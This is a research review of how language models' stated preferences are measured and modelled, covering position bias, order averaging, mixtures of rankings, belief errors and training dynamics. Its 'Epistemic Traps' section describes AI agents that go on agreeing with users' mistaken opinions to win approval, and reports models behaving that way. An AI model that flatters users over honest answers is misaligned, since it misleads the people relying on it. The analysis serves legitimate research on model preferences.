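When asked to choose between two options, a model sometimes answers "A" whichever option is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues average its answers over the two orders and record a 50–50 preference. They argue that always answering "A" is a learned way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices in many models.

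Position habits certainly settle some true ties. According to *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), Grok 3 took the first of four meaningless labels in all 50 trials. But the car example doesn't establish that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000, because the sums tested were so far apart. Suppose it also answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500. It could hardly be indifferent between the car and each of those sums while preferring $3,500 to $2,500. A mild preference and a habit of answering "A" would explain the answers better.

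Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, allow for a system having both a preference and a position habit by estimating the habit separately. In their model, the log-odds of choosing the first option equal its advantage in utility plus a constant for coming first. Suppose x has a utility 1 higher than y for some system, and the constant is 3. The system chooses x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference, but without the position habit the system would choose x 73% of the time.

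Averaging over the two option orders can hide even more than this. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, with the options in both orders. They counted how often a model's usual answer was the same letter in both orders, which random answering would produce on about 34% of dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on every dilemma when they used a client that left it little room to reason, and on 22% when they enabled reasoning. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61% to 22%. Won and colleagues don't regard the reasoned answers as the models' true values. Still, averaging DeepSeek's answers from the first client would have made it look almost perfectly neutral on dilemmas where it clearly favored one side once it could reason.

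A simpler way to find ties is to allow neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave a neutral answer 48% to 100% of the time. "It depends" may express indecision rather than indifference, but a forced choice would have recorded a preference in either case.

### From answers to other behaviour

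Answers to a questionnaire have no consequences for a model, so Wang and colleagues made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles, which replicates the main trend in *Utility Engineering* with choices that have at least a small consequence. Most models also chose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones.

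Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also replicated the original fit with seven newer models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts, as entries in a competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund a stated outcome from near the top or near the bottom of that model's own ranking.

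If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better entries for outcomes they ranked highly. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the high-utility entry in 51.2% of the comparisons they decided, which is no better than chance. The models were able to write better, since entries written under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

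Other evidence suggests that some preferences do affect effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives it. The utilities may therefore predict effort in some settings, but we can't identify those settings from the utilities' accuracy on a questionnaire. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had raised a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values, noting that answers on a few issues may not extend to others.

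*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from strategic games with those inferred from fifteen other choice tasks. It models choices with the logit formula plus some chance of a completely random answer. Both parts give tied options equal probability, so the model cannot represent a habit of taking the first one.

A language model's answers can conflict when it is asked about the same preferences in two ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a traveller's tastes to six models and asked for the most that person would pay for various flights. They also asked how much the price of one flight would have to change to make the traveller indifferent between it and another. If one flight is worth $500 to the traveller, another is worth $400 and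 both cost $300, the answer should be $100. Ford and colleagues allowed each flight to have any value and required only that adding a dollar to the price reduce the offer's value by a dollar. No such set of values fitted the average answers, and the largest conflicts were between answers to the two kinds of question. The results show that a single number per item can fail to summarise a model's answers, but they don't reveal the models' own preferences, because the questions were about somebody else's tastes.

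### One ranking or several?

A system's answers could also conflict because it has more than one set of preferences. Suppose it ranks three options in the order A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but over many trials the system chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Voters split equally among these rankings would produce the same cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in the eighteenth century.

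In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether the choices of seven language models fit a single ranking with random noise. If a system has one ranking and the same noise affects every option, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if it usually prefers x to y and y to z, it must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All seven models violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

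This doesn't by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The system then chooses y over z almost every time but x over z only 64% of the time, which violates the condition even though the mean utilities give a single ranking. But a cycle of majority choices is impossible even in their model, because the option with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's answers about whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

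Mixtures of several rankings often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied widely. On the car dilemmas, one was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. When several rankings are needed, a single utility function can still predict most majority answers, as it did for Zhou and Ackerman, while giving the wrong probabilities for individual answers.

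### Rational choices from wrong beliefs

Choices depend on beliefs as well as utilities, which makes fitted utilities hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But their prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer. News that doctors saved ten people from cholera in a rich country also implies an outbreak there, so a model could rank it below similar news from elsewhere without valuing the lives there less.

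*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) centres on mistaken beliefs. It keeps the assumption that an agent maximises its expected utility but gives the agent a model of the world that cannot represent the truth. In the main example, an AI agent wants approval and can either agree with a user's mistaken opinion or answer honestly. It believes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win it with probability 1 − θ. In reality the two probabilities, pₛ for agreeing and pₕ for honesty, need not add up to 1.

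The agent adopts the value of θ that best fits its own experience. If it agrees with users a fraction s of the time, that value is

θ = s × pₛ + (1 − s)(1 − pₕ).

Suppose an agent believes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ. It then prefers to agree if θ is above one half and to be honest if θ is below one half. Suppose also that agreeing actually wins approval 60% of the time and honesty 80%. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6 and concludes that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest learns that θ is 0.2 and stays honest. Each makes the best choice given its beliefs, but never sees the evidence that would correct them. An agent that has agreed exactly 75% of the time believes that the options tie, although honesty is better.

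| Approval for agreeing | Approval for honesty | Agent with accurate beliefs | Agent with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | Honest | Honest |
| 60% | 80% | Honest | Either, depending on its past |
| 70% | 70% | Indifferent | Either, depending on its past |
| 30% | 40% | Honest | Switches back and forth |

In the third row, agreeing and honesty have equal payoffs, but the agent with the wrong model believes they differ. If it has always agreed, it expects approval 70% of the time from agreeing and 30% of the time from honesty. Because of this false belief, which comes from its history, it keeps agreeing and would turn down a considerable bonus for honesty.

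Xu and colleagues tested models from six families and found behaviour that matched their predictions. Like total indifference, the theory could fit almost any behaviour if the false belief were chosen to suit it. Fixing the form of the belief first avoids this problem and gives definite predictions, such as the switching in the last row. But the match doesn't establish that the models contain such a belief.

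### What training corrects

The best argument for the rational-agent model is that inconsistent preferences can lose money. A system that would pay a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A can end up with A again, having lost three cents. Training that rewards making money would tend to remove this pattern.

It would do so in proportion to the cost. In a simple policy-gradient learner that chooses A with probability p, each trial changes the difference between the two actions' scores by an average of

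p(1 − p)(payoff from A − payoff from B).

When p is one half, a payoff difference of 1 changes the scores by 0.25 per trial, and a difference of 0.01 changes them by 0.0025. When the payoffs are equal, the scores change only by chance.

Payoffs alone can predict a great deal when the differences between them are large. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) discuss a game in which two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7. Both receive the lower of the two numbers. The agent that chose it gets 4 extra, or each gets 2 extra if they chose the same number. Each agent gains by going one below the other, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get 2, although both would get 9 by choosing 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms end up at 0. We can predict this without knowing the agents' starting points or the order of their options.

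The case against the rational-agent model is strongest where payoffs differ little or not at all. There the choice can depend on early samples, on the wording and order of a prompt, and on a language model's sampling temperature. Many questions in the utility studies may offer options with little or no difference in payoff. For example, a language model that prefers a parrot to a change in the law was probably never rewarded or penalized for that preference in training. Wang and colleagues likewise find it hard to trace several of their models' preferences to training objectives. Developers often reward models for tedious work, for instance, yet the models choose less of it.

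### Can a hidden payoff rescue the model?

Harsanyi kept his players rational at apparent ties by giving each a small private payoff. The same device fits the system that always takes the first option, if being first is worth, say, five cents to it. Some such payoff fits any choices already made, so whether it predicts anything depends on what happens when the payoffs change. Suppose A comes first, and A and B are otherwise equally good:

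| How the system chooses | If B pays 1 cent more | If B pays 10 cents more |
|---|---|---|
| **First place is worth 5 cents** | A | B |
| **First place settles exact ties only** | B | B |
| **It takes the first option regardless** | A | A |

A hidden payoff of fixed size therefore makes a prediction that an experimenter could test by raising the bonus a little at a time. GPT-4o's choices between money and a car rule out the last row for that question, because a large enough change in the sum overrode its habit, but they don't distinguish between the other two rows.

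The payoff should also stay the same when nothing relevant to it changes. Won and colleagues' results make this doubtful for language models, because the models' tendency to choose a particular letter weakened sharply when the researchers changed how they accessed the models and allowed reasoning. We could give the model a different hidden payoff for every setting and every wording, but that would not explain its choices.

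Harsanyi's model also predicts proportions close to equilibrium, because the players adjust to one another. The language models in Foster's games hadn't adjusted to an opponent. Their even split came only from how he varied the order of the options.

A hidden payoff can match a learner's current choices but wrongly predict how they will change with further training. After ten lucky samples of A, with both actions paying 1, the policy-gradient learner chooses A 91% of the time. A logit player with λ = 1 would choose A that often if A were worth about 2.3 more than B, so a hidden payoff of that size matches the learner's choices. If B then pays 1.1 and training resumes, the average update favours B, whatever the learner's current probability of choosing A. It would favour A if A really paid an extra 2.3. We could say that training changes the hidden payoff, but we would then need the training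 rule to predict the learner's choices, and the hidden payoff would add nothing to that prediction.
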